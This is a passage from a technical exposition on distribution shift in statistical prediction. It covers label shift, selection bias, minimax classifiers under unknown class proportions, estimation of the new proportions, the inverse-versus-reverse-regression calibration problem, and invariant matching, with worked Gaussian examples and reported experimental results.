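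A label-shift correction can then miss the best predictor even if the analyst knows the new distribution of Y exactly. After the shift by 3, the correction adds 3/4 to the regression (P + C)/2, which is half of the 3/2 that the best predictor adds. The correction relies on P(P | Y) staying fixed, which would mean that average exposure had risen by 3/2 along with severity, but exposure has not changed. The correction lowers the risk from 11/4 to 17/16, compared with 1/2 for the best predictor. After the hard intervention, the distribution of Y is the same as in training, so the correction leaves the regression unchanged. The regression then has a risk of 1, while (2/3)C would have a risk of 2/3.

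If no hidden variable confounds the outcome with its effects, the remedy is to apply the update separately for each value of the causes:

p′(y | causes, effects) ∝ p(y | causes, effects) · p′(y | causes)/p(y | causes).

This requires knowing which covariates are causes and how the outcome depends on them after the intervention, which is much harder to find out than the outcome's overall frequency. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, find that in linear models, once the causes are known, a problem with both causes and effects can be reduced to a problem with effects only. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) also treats causes and effects separately, but assumes that only the distribution of the causes changes. P(Y | X) then stays fixed when X includes all the covariates, which is covariate shift. An intervention on Y would violate that assumption.

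If all the covariates are causes of Y, an intervention on Y leaves P(X) alone and changes P(Y | X). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues call this concept shift in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes concept shift as the most severe form of distribution shift and gives changes in diagnostic criteria as an example. The same new strain can therefore produce label shift in one dataset and concept shift in another, depending on which covariates each contains.

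### Selecting cases by their outcome

The distribution of Y can also change because of how researchers collect the data. In a case-control study, they recruit people with a disease and people without it, often in equal numbers, whatever the prevalence in the population. Castro and colleagues distinguish this kind of selection from changes in the process that generates the data. Other work, such as *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), groups the two together, listing selection bias alongside season and geography as common causes of a change in prevalence.

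If selection depends only on Y, it is random among people with the same outcome, so it leaves P(X | Y) unchanged whatever the causal relationship between X and Y. Label shift therefore doesn't prove that the outcome causes the covariates. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define prior probability shift as appearing only in problems where Y causes X, but selection on Y satisfies the same equations when X causes Y. Le Folgoc and colleagues study this situation, assuming that the covariates cause or precede the outcome and that the sampling depends on the outcome.

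To compare selection with intervention in the running example, suppose the test set over-represents severe cases so that Y has mean 3 and variance 2. Y has the same distribution after the shift by 3.

| | Shift in the equation for Y | Selection on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y | 3 | 3 |
| Mean of P | 0 | 3/2 |
| Mean of C | 3 | 3 |
| Risk of P | 10 | 13/4 |
| Risk of C | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of (P + C)/2 | 11/4 | 17/16 |
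| Risk of 3/4 + (P + C)/2 | 17/16 | 1/2 |

Selecting severely ill patients also selects people with above-average exposure, so selection changes the mean of P, while the intervention does not. The last row shows the regression after the label-shift update. The update is exactly right under selection, even though one of the covariates causes Y.

Selection still harms the parent-based predictor, raising its risk from 1 to 13/4. It can do much more damage when the outcome is a rare disease. Suppose 1% of a population develops the disease, and a case-control study includes equal numbers of people with and without it. For every value of the covariates, the odds of disease are then 99 times as high in the sample as in the population. A model that used only causes of the disease and fitted the sample perfectly would assign a probability of about 67% to someone whose true probability is 2%. The update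 corrects this error if the analyst knows the population prevalence.

An analyst who observes a cause of the outcome may be able to tell selection from intervention without test labels. In the example, an increase in average exposure points to selection or to a change in exposure itself, since intervening on Y can't change exposure. If all the covariates are unconfounded effects of Y, selection and intervention can produce the same data. The analyst then can't tell them apart, but the same correction works for both.

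These results require selection to depend only on the outcome. Saerens and colleagues state this requirement. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) gives a weaker version for case-control studies, in which selection must be independent of exposure among people with the same disease status and certain other variables in common. Real datasets may not meet either condition. Castro and colleagues describe a collection of skin images with biopsy results, where doctors order a biopsy only if the lesion looks suspicious, so selection depends on the image. Hospital admission, which they list as an example of selection on the outcome, often depends on symptoms too. If those symptoms are among the covariates, P(X | Y) changes.

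The difference between selection and intervention also matters when researchers simulate label shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) treats label shift as an intervention on Y and simulates it by weighting recorded cases according to their outcome. This weighting imitates selection, and it gives the same result as an intervention if the covariates are unconfounded effects of the outcome. But if the covariates include a cause of the outcome, such as smoking, the weighting also changes the share of smokers, which an intervention on the outcome would not do.

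## Worst-case classification when class proportions can change

An analyst who doesn't know the new class proportions can look for a classifier whose error stays acceptable whatever they are. Suppose the outcome takes finitely many values, or classes, and the change is a label shift, so P(X | Y) stays fixed.

### The worst case is the worst class

Let R_y(f) be the class-conditional risk of a classifier f, its expected loss among cases whose true class is y. If class y has proportion p(y) in the test data, the overall risk is

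R(f) = Σ_y p(y) R_y(f).

Each R_y(f) depends only on f and on the distribution of the covariates in class y, so it is the same in training and test data, and only the weights p(y) change. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. The worst-case risk over all proportions is therefore the largest class-conditional risk. Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2021), in *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning*, conclude that a change in proportions is most dangerous for classifiers with very unequal class-conditional risks. The medical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has equal class-conditional risks, so its error rate is 10% at any prevalence.

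Training on unbalanced data tends to produce unequal risks, because the overall training error depends mostly on the common classes. As a worked example, let Y be +1 or −1, and let X be normal with variance 1 and mean equal to Y. Class +1 makes up 90% of the training data. The log-likelihood ratio of the two classes at X = x is 2x, so if class +1 has proportion π, the classifier with the smallest error predicts +1 whenever

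x > −½ log(π / (1 − π)).

For π = 0.9, this threshold is about −1.10. It misclassifies 1.8% of class +1 and 53.9% of class −1, which gives an overall error of 7.0%. A threshold of 0 misclassifies 15.9% of each class.

The error of the training-optimal threshold rises to 27.9% if the classes become equally common, and to 48.7% if class −1 makes up 90% of the test data. The error of the threshold 0 stays at 15.9% whatever the class proportions. The training-optimal threshold has the lower error only while class +1 makes up more than about 73% of cases.

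### Least favourable proportions

The minimax classifier minimises the largest class-conditional risk. The usual way to find it uses the Bayes rule, the classifier with the smallest overall risk for given class proportions. Its risk is called the Bayes risk, and the least favourable proportions are those that maximise it.

If the Bayes rule for some class proportions has the same risk r in every class, it is minimax. Any other classifier has an overall risk of at least r at those proportions, so its risk must be at least r in at least one class. In the example, the threshold 0 is the Bayes rule for equal proportions and has an error rate of 15.9% in both classes. Therefore, no classifier based on X can guarantee a lower error rate for all class proportions.

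With two classes, the risk of any fixed classifier, plotted against the proportion of one class, is a straight line whose ends are its two class-conditional risks. The Bayes risk is the lower envelope of all these lines, so it is a concave curve, and each Bayes rule's line touches it at the proportions for which that rule is optimal. If the curve has a smooth peak between the two ends, the line that touches it there is flat, so that rule's two class-conditional risks are equal. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, prove a version of this result for any number of classes.

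Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues also describe a case in which the peak is a kink. In one class, X is close to 0 in 80% of cases and close to 2 in the rest. In the other, it is close to 3 in 80% of cases and close to 1 in the rest. The classifier may use only a single threshold. At equal proportions, two different thresholds tie for the smallest error. Working out the numbers shows that one threshold misclassifies about 8% of the first class and 23% of the second, and the other does the reverse. Tossing a coin for each case to decide which threshold to apply gives an error of 15.5% in both classes, while the best single threshold gives 16.9%. They consider such cases uncommon in practice, and suggest that a kink may mean the classifier is too simple for the data.

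A common precaution is to train as if all classes were equally frequent. This minimises the average of the class-conditional risks, not the largest. Equal weighting gives the minimax classifier in the normal example only because the two classes are mirror images. If some classes are harder to recognise than others, the least favourable proportions generally give the harder classes more weight.

### Training a minimax classifier

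We know P(X | Y) exactly in the normal example, but not for images, where a rare class may have only a few dozen training cases. Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, train a neural network by alternately improving it for a set of target class proportions and shifting those proportions towards the classes with the highest error.

An obvious way to train for the target proportions is to multiply the loss in each class by the ratio of its target proportion to its training proportion. But a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so every loss is close to zero and the weights hardly matter. Choi and Seo instead add

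τ(log p_train(y) − log p_target(y))

to the network's score for each class y when they compute the loss. If the target proportion of a class is higher than its training proportion, this term is negative, and training has to raise the network's own score for that class to compensate. With τ = 1 and ideal training, the scores give the correct probabilities under the target proportions, as the posterior update would.

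Earlier methods updated the target proportions using the estimated error rate of each class, which is unreliable when a class has few cases. Choi and Seo use only the ranking of these estimates, moving the target proportions 1% of the way towards a uniform distribution over the M classes with the highest estimated error. In a calculation based on the error rates of one network, 16 cases per class were enough to place the class with the highest true error among the three with the highest estimated error, with a probability above 99%. They estimate the errors on a fifth of the training data, which they keep out of the first step because errors on data the network has already fitted would be close to zero. At the end, they fix the target proportions and fine-tune the network on all the training data.

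They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, after removing images to make the classes unbalanced. In the most unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, five classes had only 1% as many training images as the other five. The table gives averages over five runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, which equals the accuracy on a test set where all classes are equally common.

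| Training method | Worst-class accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (cross-entropy) | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| Logit adjustment for equal proportions | 41.7% | 72.2% |
| Earlier minimax method | 27.4% | 64.5% |
| Choi and Seo | 51.5% | 65.9% |

Accuracy on the worst class improves, but balanced accuracy is about 6 points lower than with logit adjustment. The class accuracies also remain far from equal, so the network has not reached the textbook solution, and its error on a test set containing only the worst class would still be almost 50%. In other settings, the advantage was smaller or absent. On CIFAR-100 with the small classes a tenth the size of the large ones, worst-class accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 14.8% for the best competitor, a difference within the variation between runs. On a mildly unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a method that adjusts only for class size did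 better, at 76.9% versus 74.5%.

### Is it too cautious?

A guarantee over all class proportions covers test sets that consist entirely of the worst class. If such test sets are unrealistic, the guarantee can greatly increase error at the proportions that do occur. In the normal example, the minimax rule has an error of 15.9% at the training proportions, which is more than twice the optimum and higher than the 10% error from always predicting +1.

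Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a direct-marketing campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that sending a letter costs 1 and that every buyer who receives one spends 10. In the worst case, there are no buyers, so every letter loses money. The minimax strategy is therefore to send none, which gives up every sale.

They propose minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the difference between a classifier's risk and the Bayes risk at the same proportions. A company with no information about individual customers would then send letters to a random 90% of them. If nobody were a buyer, the wasted letters would give a regret of 0.9 per person. If everyone were a buyer, the regret would also be 0.9, because the company would miss a profit of 9 on each of the 10% who got no letter. But minimax regret differs from minimax risk only when the loss from a correct decision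 differs between classes. If every correct decision has zero loss and all proportions are possible, as in the normal example, the two criteria select the same classifier.

Another reply is to guard only against plausible proportions. Gilet and colleagues ask experts for a lower and an upper bound on the proportion of each class, then minimise the largest risk within those bounds. The solution is again a Bayes rule, but for the least favourable proportions within the bounds. In the normal example, if class +1 will make up between 70% and 95% of cases, the least favourable proportion is 70%, because it is closest to one half. Minimising regret over the same range now gives a different rule, because the Bayes risk is no longer the same at both ends.

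| Rule | Threshold | Error at 95% | Error at 90% | Error at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-optimal | −1.10 | 4.4% | 7.0% | 17.4% |
| Minimax regret, 70–95% | −0.82 | 5.4% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Minimax risk, 70–95% | −0.42 | 8.8% | 9.8% | 13.9% |
| Minimax risk, all proportions | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Best possible | varies | 4.0% | 7.0% | 13.9% |

The regret rule stays within 1.4 percentage points of the best possible error across the range, and its error at the training proportions is only slightly above the best possible. It is probably the most attractive choice in the table for an analyst who trusts the range. However, none of the restricted rules has a guarantee outside the range. If class +1 fell to 10%, the rule with threshold −0.42 would have an error of 26%.

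Gilet and colleagues tested their method on data from the Framingham Heart Study, in which 15% of 3,658 patients developed coronary heart disease within ten years. They started with the training proportions and gradually widened the range until it included the least favourable ones. As the range widened, the classifier became better at identifying patients who went on to develop the disease, but the upper limit it could guarantee on overall error rose. They suggest that experts adjust the bounds until they find an acceptable compromise. Bounds chosen this way partly reflect how much the experts care about each class, so they are not purely a forecast of the proportions.

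### Estimating the new proportions

A minimax classifier makes no use of the test data. If unlabelled test cases are available, an analyst can often do better by estimating the new proportions and then applying the posterior update. Under label shift, the test covariates have the distribution

p′(x) = Σ_y p′(y) p(x | y),

a mixture of the class distributions from training in which only the weights are unknown.

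One method relies on the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it assigns cases of each true class to each predicted class. Suppose the training-optimal threshold of −1.10 labels 76.1% of new cases as +1. In training, it gave this label to 98.2% of class +1 and 53.9% of class −1. The true proportion π therefore satisfies

0.761 = 0.982π + 0.539(1 − π),

which gives π = 0.5. Counting the predicted labels would have overstated the proportion by 26 percentage points. After the update, the threshold is 0, and the error falls from 27.9% to 15.9%.

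With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of this estimate is about 3 percentage points. An estimation error of that size would raise the classification error by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because small changes in the threshold have almost no effect near the optimum. With 100 cases, the standard error is about 10 points, and the analyst may prefer a classifier that is safe over a range around the estimate.

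The other main method is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Saerens and colleagues applied to this problem. It starts from the training proportions and updates the class probabilities of every test case. It then averages these probabilities to get a new estimate of the proportions, and repeats the two steps until the estimate stops changing.

Both methods need class distributions that are linearly independent, meaning that no class distribution is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, this requires only that the two distributions differ. With three, the condition fails if, for example, the covariates in class C are distributed like an equal mixture of those in A and B. A test set containing only C would then be indistinguishable from one split evenly between A and B. Lecestre shows that estimation also gets harder as the class distributions get closer to linear dependence.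 The same analysis proves that maximum-likelihood estimation, which is what EM computes, is robust to a small share of test cases that belong to none of the known classes. The resulting error depends on the size of that share, regardless of what those cases look like.

EM also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the cases to which the classifier assigns a probability of 80% should belong to the class. Neural networks are often overconfident, so analysts usually recalibrate them on labelled validation data. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, tested the effect of calibration by drawing new class proportions for CIFAR-10 at random and computing the mean squared error of the estimated ratios between test and training proportions. For the most extreme shifts, with 2,500 validation images, the error was 0.050 for counting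 predicted labels, 0.014 for EM without calibration, and 0.0009 for EM with the best calibration method. Without calibration, a confusion-matrix method was more accurate than EM, with an error of 0.005.

Correcting for a shift can also be worse than ignoring it. With mild shifts and only 1,000 validation images, the same calibrated version of EM had an error of 0.0043, three times that of counting predicted labels. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that first counts the classes of the most confident predictions, then goes through the remaining cases in order of confidence, updating the estimated proportions after each one. With good calibration, it was more accurate than EM throughout their experiments, but in this small-sample setting its error of 0.0022 was still higher than that of counting predicted labels.

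Better estimates of the proportions did not reliably produce better classifiers. Under the most extreme shifts, Zhang and colleagues found that adapting the classifier raised accuracy slightly but substantially reduced average recall (the share of each class that the classifier recognises, averaged over classes). Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that current adaptation methods are not consistently effective. The loss of recall could occur even with perfectly known proportions, because the update accepts more errors on rare classes to reduce the overall error, just as the threshold of −1.10 misclassifies more than half of class −1. A different objective, such as the minimax criterion, would better suit someone who cares about every class equally.

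### What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

The usefulness of unlabelled test data depends on the causal direction. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning*, analyse this for models with one cause, one effect and no confounding, where the analyst knows the form of the distributions but not their parameters. If X causes Y, one set of parameters determines P(X) and a separate set determines P(Y | X). Unlabelled cases give information only about the first set, but prediction requires the second. If P(Y | X) has changed, the expected loss stays above the optimum however many labelled training cases and unlabelled test cases the analyst has. The analyst in the running example who observes only P is in this position.

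If Y causes X, the distribution of the covariates is a mixture that depends on both the class proportions and the class distributions, so unlabelled cases carry information about everything the predictor needs. Suppose there are m labelled training cases, n unlabelled test cases and k classes, and only the proportions have changed. Wu and colleagues show that the excess loss, measured with the logarithmic loss, then shrinks at the rate

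1/n + k/(n + m).

The first term is the error from estimating the new class proportions, which only the test data help reduce. The second is the error from estimating the class distributions, which both datasets help reduce. A very large training set therefore makes the second term negligible but leaves the first unchanged.

In their model, unlabelled data can suffice even when P(X | Y) changes too, at a rate of (k + 1)/n. This result depends heavily on knowing the form of the class distributions. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* and reach the opposite conclusion. They study prediction sets, which list several possible labels and should contain the true one with a stated probability in every class. If the joint distribution can change in any way, two test distributions can produce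 the same observable data but require different sets. A method without test labels must then make its sets larger than necessary for at least one of them. With K classes of roughly equal size, the number of labelled test cases needed for a given precision grows in proportion to K log K.

In the normal example, an undetected change in P(X | Y) can make the correction increase the error. Suppose the class proportions stay at 90% and 10%, but the mean of X in class −1 moves from −1 to −2, which makes the classes easier to separate. The confusion-matrix method attributes the additional low values to a larger class −1. It estimates the proportion of class +1 as 82%, which moves the threshold from −1.10 to −0.76. The error is 4.6% with the correction and 3.5% without it.

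## Predicting the outcome from its effects when the outcome is intervened on

A numerical outcome, such as severity, can move to values that never occurred in training. The parent-based predictor misses this move if it comes from a change in the outcome's own equation. A predictor built on effects can follow it, because the effects respond to the outcome's actual value. Berarducci and colleagues point out that, in their simulation, the shift on Y carries over to its child and makes the child useful for robust prediction, although the child does not influence Y.

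### The inverse predictor and how far to shrink it

In the running example, C = Y + e_C holds under every intervention on Y. The error of the predictor vC is

Y − vC = (1 − v)Y − v e_C.

Since e_C is independent of Y and has variance 1, the risk is

(1 − v)²E[Y²] + v².

Interventions on Y can change only E[Y²]. If E[Y²] has no upper limit, the worst-case risk is finite only for v = 1, which gives the inverse predictor C and a risk of 1. If E[Y²] is at most m, the best weight is v = m/(m + 1), and the worst-case risk is also m/(m + 1).

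In training, E[Y²] is 2, so the regression weight of 2/3 is the minimax choice for m = 2. The regression uses the right variable, but it shrinks the symptom score towards the training mean of zero. For a patient with severity y, it predicts 2y/3 on average, which is too low by y/3. The reduction in noise more than makes up for this bias in training, but not after a large shift, because the bias grows with severity. The table compares the two weights with 11/12, the best weight for m = 11, which is the value of E[Y²] after a shift by 3.

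| Predictor | Training | Y shifted by 3 | Y shifted by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (11/12)C | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.55 |
| (2/3)C | 0.67 | 1.67 | 11.78 |

If the noise is Gaussian and hard interventions on Y are possible, using a nonlinear function of C or adding P cannot improve on these worst-case values. Suppose an intervention makes Y normal with mean 0 and variance m, independent of P. Then P is uninformative, and the best predictor of Y is C times m/(m + 1). Its risk, the lowest possible under this intervention, is also m/(m + 1), which approaches 1 as m grows.

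The analyst still has to choose m. The method of Berarducci and colleagues in effect derives it from two training environments and a parameter γ, which sets how far beyond the observed differences the guarantee should extend. Suppose C is the only covariate, one environment is the original training distribution, and the other has Y shifted by 3. Their formula then corresponds to m = (13 + 9γ)/2. With γ = 0, m is the average of E[Y²] in the two environments. With γ = 1, it is the larger of the two, 11, and as γ grows the weight approaches 1. They use cross-validation to choose the γ that looks most stable across the observed environments, but this cannot show how large the next intervention will be.

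The constant risk of C also depends on the effect responding linearly to Y. Blöbaum, Washio and Shimizu (2016) emphasise in *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* that the error in predicting a cause from its effect depends on both the noise and the shape of the function linking them. Suppose the symptom score rises by only half a point per unit of severity once severity exceeds 3. Solving the equation for Y then doubles the noise, so the risk for very ill patients is about 4. If the score has a ceiling, it cannot distinguish between patients who have reached it. An intervention on Y can therefore increase the inverse predictor's error without changing the effect's equation, by moving Y to values at which the effect responds less. The training data may contain too few patients with such values to show that the response flattens.

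### Several effects

Let Y have several effects, X = aY + ε, where the vector a holds the strength of each effect. The noise ε is independent of Y and has covariance matrix Σ. The error of a linear predictor wᵀX is (1 − wᵀa)Y − wᵀε. If E[Y²] is unbounded, wᵀa has to equal 1, and the analyst can only choose the weights that minimise the remaining noise variance, wᵀΣw. The solution is

w = Σ⁻¹a / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a),

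with a risk of 1/(aᵀΣ⁻¹a). Tsukuma (2003), in *On Estimation in Multivariate Linear Calibration with Elliptical Errors*, gives a more general version as the maximum-likelihood estimate under normal noise with known coefficients and covariances.

For example, two symptom scores that each equal Y plus independent noise of variance 1 get equal weights, and their average has a risk of 1/2. If the noises have a correlation of 1/2, the weights stay equal but the risk is 3/4. A variable D = C + e_D, which Y affects only through C, gets no weight when C is available, because it is a noisier copy of C.

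Shrinkage matters less when the outcome has many measured effects. With ten independent scores, the training regression multiplies their average by 20/21. Shifting Y by 3 raises the regression's risk from 0.095 to 0.116, while the unshrunk average has a risk of 0.1 with or without the shift. With many good measurements of the outcome's effects, using the training regression therefore adds little risk unless the shift is very large.

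### The calibration problem

Statisticians call the choice between C and (2/3)C the calibration problem. In *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, Parker, Vining and colleagues describe a NASA case in which sensors on a research aircraft convert the angle of each control surface into an electrical signal. Engineers set the angle precisely in the laboratory and record the signal, but in flight they see only the signal and have to infer the angle. They can fit the signal as a function of the angle and solve for the angle, or regress the angle on the signal directly.

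The names for the two methods differ between papers. Parker and colleagues use "inverse regression" for solving the fitted equation, which gives the inverse predictor. Tsukuma calls this the "classical" estimator and uses "inverse regression" for the direct regression of the angle on the signal. The rest of this section uses Parker and colleagues' name for that direct regression, "reverse regression".

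In 1967, Krutchkoff recommended reverse regression because it had a lower mean squared error than classical regression in simulations. Berkson and Halperin replied that, in large samples, it has the lower error only when the true value lies in an interval around the mean of the calibration values. This interval can be wide, although Parker and colleagues call it small. In the running example, (2/3)C has a lower error than C for every patient whose severity is between −√5 and √5, which is 89% of the training population if the noise is Gaussian. Krutchkoff's advice therefore suits new cases that resemble the calibration sample, but not the cases produced by a large intervention on the outcome. *Exact Mean Squared Error Comparisons of the Inverse and Classical* (1996) proves that neither method has the lower mean squared error for all true values.

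Blöbaum and colleagues nevertheless call solving the fitted equation "clearly the better choice" for predicting a cause. In their example, the cause is uniform between 0 and 1, and the effect E equals the cause plus uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5. When E is 1, the inverse predictor gives 1, but the least-squares prediction E/2 + 0.25 gives 0.75, which they describe as highly biased. But least squares has half the expected squared error of the inverse predictor in this example, 1/24 compared with 1/12. Even if the cause were always 0 or 1, the ends of its training range, the two would only tie. Their preference therefore makes sense only if the cause can leave its training range, or if bias matters more than squared error.

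When the coefficients are estimated, the inverse predictor divides by an estimated slope. Williams argued in 1969 that this makes the predictor's variance infinite, because a normally distributed slope estimate can be arbitrarily close to zero. Parker and colleagues answer that this hardly matters for a precise instrument, whose slope may be a hundred standard deviations from zero. They simulated calibration by the inverse predictor and by reverse regression, using six readings on a scale from −1 to 1. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% prediction intervals at the end of the scale were about 0.62 wide for both methods. At 0.5, they were 6.5 wide for the inverse predictor and 2.9 for reverse regression.

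More calibration data improve the inverse predictor but do not remove the bias of reverse regression. Parker and colleagues show that reverse regression pulls estimates about 20% towards the centre, however many readings there are, when the noise is 0.5 and half of the readings are at each end of the scale. The case for the inverse predictor is therefore strongest when the training set is large and the outcome may move far from its training values.

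### Removing other influences on an effect

The causes of the outcome remain useful if they also directly affect the outcome's effects. Suppose again that exposure raises the symptom score, so that C = Y + P + e_C. An analyst who records exposure can predict Y with C − P, which equals Y + e_C and has a risk of 1 under every intervention on Y or P. Exposure gets a negative weight even though it makes people more ill, because it is used only to remove its direct effect from the symptom score.

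Without a record of exposure, the analyst would fit the wrong equation. In the training data, the regression of C on Y has a slope of 3/2, as in the earlier discussion of confounding. Solving it for Y gives the predictor (2/3)C. After a shift of s in the equation for Y, its risk is (s² + 6)/9, which is 2/3 in training but almost 12 when s = 10. The inverse predictor is safe only if the analyst accounts for everything that affects both Y and the covariates used to predict it.

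### A stable conditional distribution and a stable error

Other variables that act on an effect can serve the same purpose. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody has recorded, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin because of the risk of heart disease.

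Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that no set of covariates X_S has a stable P(Y | X_S) if the mechanism that generates the outcome can vary arbitrarily. In the running example, a shift by 3 changes the distribution of Y whether we condition on P, C, both or neither. But the error of the inverse predictor, −e_C, has the same distribution under every intervention on Y.

These two kinds of stability justify different statements about a prediction. With Gaussian noise, the interval C ± 1.96 contains the severity of 95% of patients in every environment, and of 95% of patients at any given severity. But it does not contain the severity of 95% of patients with a given score. In training, the few patients with a score of 6 have an average severity of 4. Their interval runs from 4.04 to 7.96 and covers only 48% of them. A doctor who wants to know how ill patients with that score usually are needs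 P(Y | C), which changes with every shift in severity.

Subbaswamy and colleagues remove the unstable mechanisms from the model and predict with the rest, instead of searching for a stable P(Y | X_S). In their example, if the outcome's mechanism varies, this leaves the distribution of pain given cancer and aspirin use. They rescale it to sum to 1 over the possible outcomes, which treats all outcome values as equally likely beforehand. For a binary outcome, this means equal class proportions, which are not always the least favourable.

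For a linear Gaussian model, the calculation again gives the inverse predictor. If the pain score equals bY + cA plus noise, where A is aspirin use, the rescaled distribution has mean (pain − cA)/b. This predictor's error is the noise in the pain score divided by b, however the equation for Y changes. The predictor uses aspirin use to correct the pain score but not as evidence of cancer, because the association between aspirin use and cancer changes when the outcome's mechanism changes.

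In simulations of this model, Subbaswamy and colleagues varied the coefficient of smoking in the equation for the outcome between −10 and 10. The loss of their estimator appeared constant, as the formula predicts, while the loss of ordinary regression grew quickly with distance from the training environments. Ordinary regression did better close to those environments. The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues looks for a stable set of covariates, but this model has none. In 60% of 500 repetitions, the method used all the covariates. In the rest it tended to use none, which made it worse overall than ordinary regression. The estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues needs no data from the test environment, but the analyst must know the causal graph and which mechanisms may change.

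### Learning the new equation from unlabelled cases

A fixed function of the covariates cannot guarantee a risk below 1 in the running example, but an analyst with unlabelled test cases can often do better. Du and Xiang (2022), in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, proposed predicting one covariate from others and using that prediction as an additional covariate. In their later, more general paper, Du and Xiang explain the idea with a linear model of two equations:

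Y = aX₁ + X₂ + N  
X₃ = Y + X₁ + N₃

Here X₁, X₂, N and N₃ are independent and standard normal, and the coefficient a changes between environments. Since X₃ − X₁ equals Y + N₃, it predicts Y with a risk of 1 for every value of a. The best predictor from all three covariates has a risk of 1/2, but it depends on a:

E[Y | X] = ½(a − 1)X₁ + ½X₂ + ½X₃.

If a was 1 in training and is 4 in the test environment, the parent-based predictor X₁ + X₂ has a risk of 10, and the training regression ½X₂ + ½X₃ has a risk of 2.75.

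The test covariates reveal the new value of a. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₃ = (1 + a)X₁ + X₂ + N + N₃, so a regression of X₃ on X₁ and X₂ needs no outcomes and estimates 1 + a. Let X₄ be the resulting prediction of X₃. Then

E[Y | X] = ½X₄ − X₁ + ½X₃,

and the coefficients in this formula are the same for every a. The analyst learns them from labelled training data, recomputes X₄ from unlabelled test data, and obtains a risk of 1/2 in the limit of a large test sample. Two training environments with different values of a are enough. One is not, because X₄ would then be an exact linear combination of X₁ and X₂, and the regression could not separate them.

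Du and Xiang call a relation of this kind an invariant matching property. In general, the best linear predictor of Y from some set of covariates equals a multiple of the prediction of one covariate from others, plus a linear function of the covariates, with the same coefficients in every environment. The relation holds because both predictions change between environments only through the causal function (aX₁ + X₂ in the example), so one can eliminate that function and write one prediction in terms of the other. The conditional distribution of Y is then stable given X₁, X₂, X₃ and the recomputed X₄, although it is not stable given any fixed set of covariates.

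Du and Xiang therefore require Y to have at least one child. Without one, X₄ would contain no information about a. A child is not always enough, because the changes cancel out for some exceptional coefficient values. The choice of which covariate to predict also matters. Predicting X₂ from X₁ and X₃ gives another invariant formula, but it fails if someone intervenes on X₂. Predicting X₁ from X₂ and X₃ gives no invariant formula.

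The relation fails when the noise variance of Y changes, because that changes how much weight the child should get. The table shows the consequences for the running example, where the matched predictor is half of C plus half of the prediction of C from P in the test data. It gives the predictor's risk with a large number of test cases and the lowest risk any predictor could reach if the noise is Gaussian.

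| Intervention on Y | C | (P + C)/2 | Matched predictor | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shift by 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient changed from 1 to −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise variance raised to 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Hard, mean 0, variance 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

For changes in noise variance, Du and Xiang use a relation that recovers only the new causal function. In their model it is X₄ − X₁, which equals aX₁ + X₂. Its risk is the noise variance of Y, so X₃ − X₁ is the better predictor whenever that variance exceeds 1. In the running example, an analyst could instead estimate the new noise variance. The variance of C around its prediction from P is the noise variance of Y plus that of C. If the noise variance of C is still 1, subtracting it gives the noise variance of Y, which determines the best weights. This would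 reach the last column of the table, but it requires the noise variance of C to stay fixed too.

Even when only the coefficient or the mean changes, the method needs a batch of test cases. In the running example, estimating the regression of C on P from n unlabelled cases adds about 1/n to the risk. This is negligible for a hospital with hundreds of new patients, but a doctor who sees the first patient after the change has to rely on a fixed predictor such as C.

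### Experiments with invariant matching

An analyst who does not know the causal graph has to search for matching relations. Du and Xiang's algorithm tries every possible choice of covariates, tests whether each resulting relation holds across the training environments, and averages the predictions of the most accurate relations that pass. Their formula gives about 33,000 combinations for 8 covariates and 143 million for 15, and they consider an exhaustive search impractical for about 15 or more.

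They tested the algorithm on 500 random linear models with nine variables, using five training and five test environments with 300 cases each. When they intervened only on Y, they changed some of its coefficients by up to 2 in training and up to 10 in testing, and also shifted Y. Invariant matching had lower errors than ordinary regression. Anchor regression and stabilised regression, which averages over sets of covariates with a stable relationship to the outcome, did not improve on ordinary regression. The comparison favours invariant matching because neither of the other two methods allows for changes in the outcome's coefficients.

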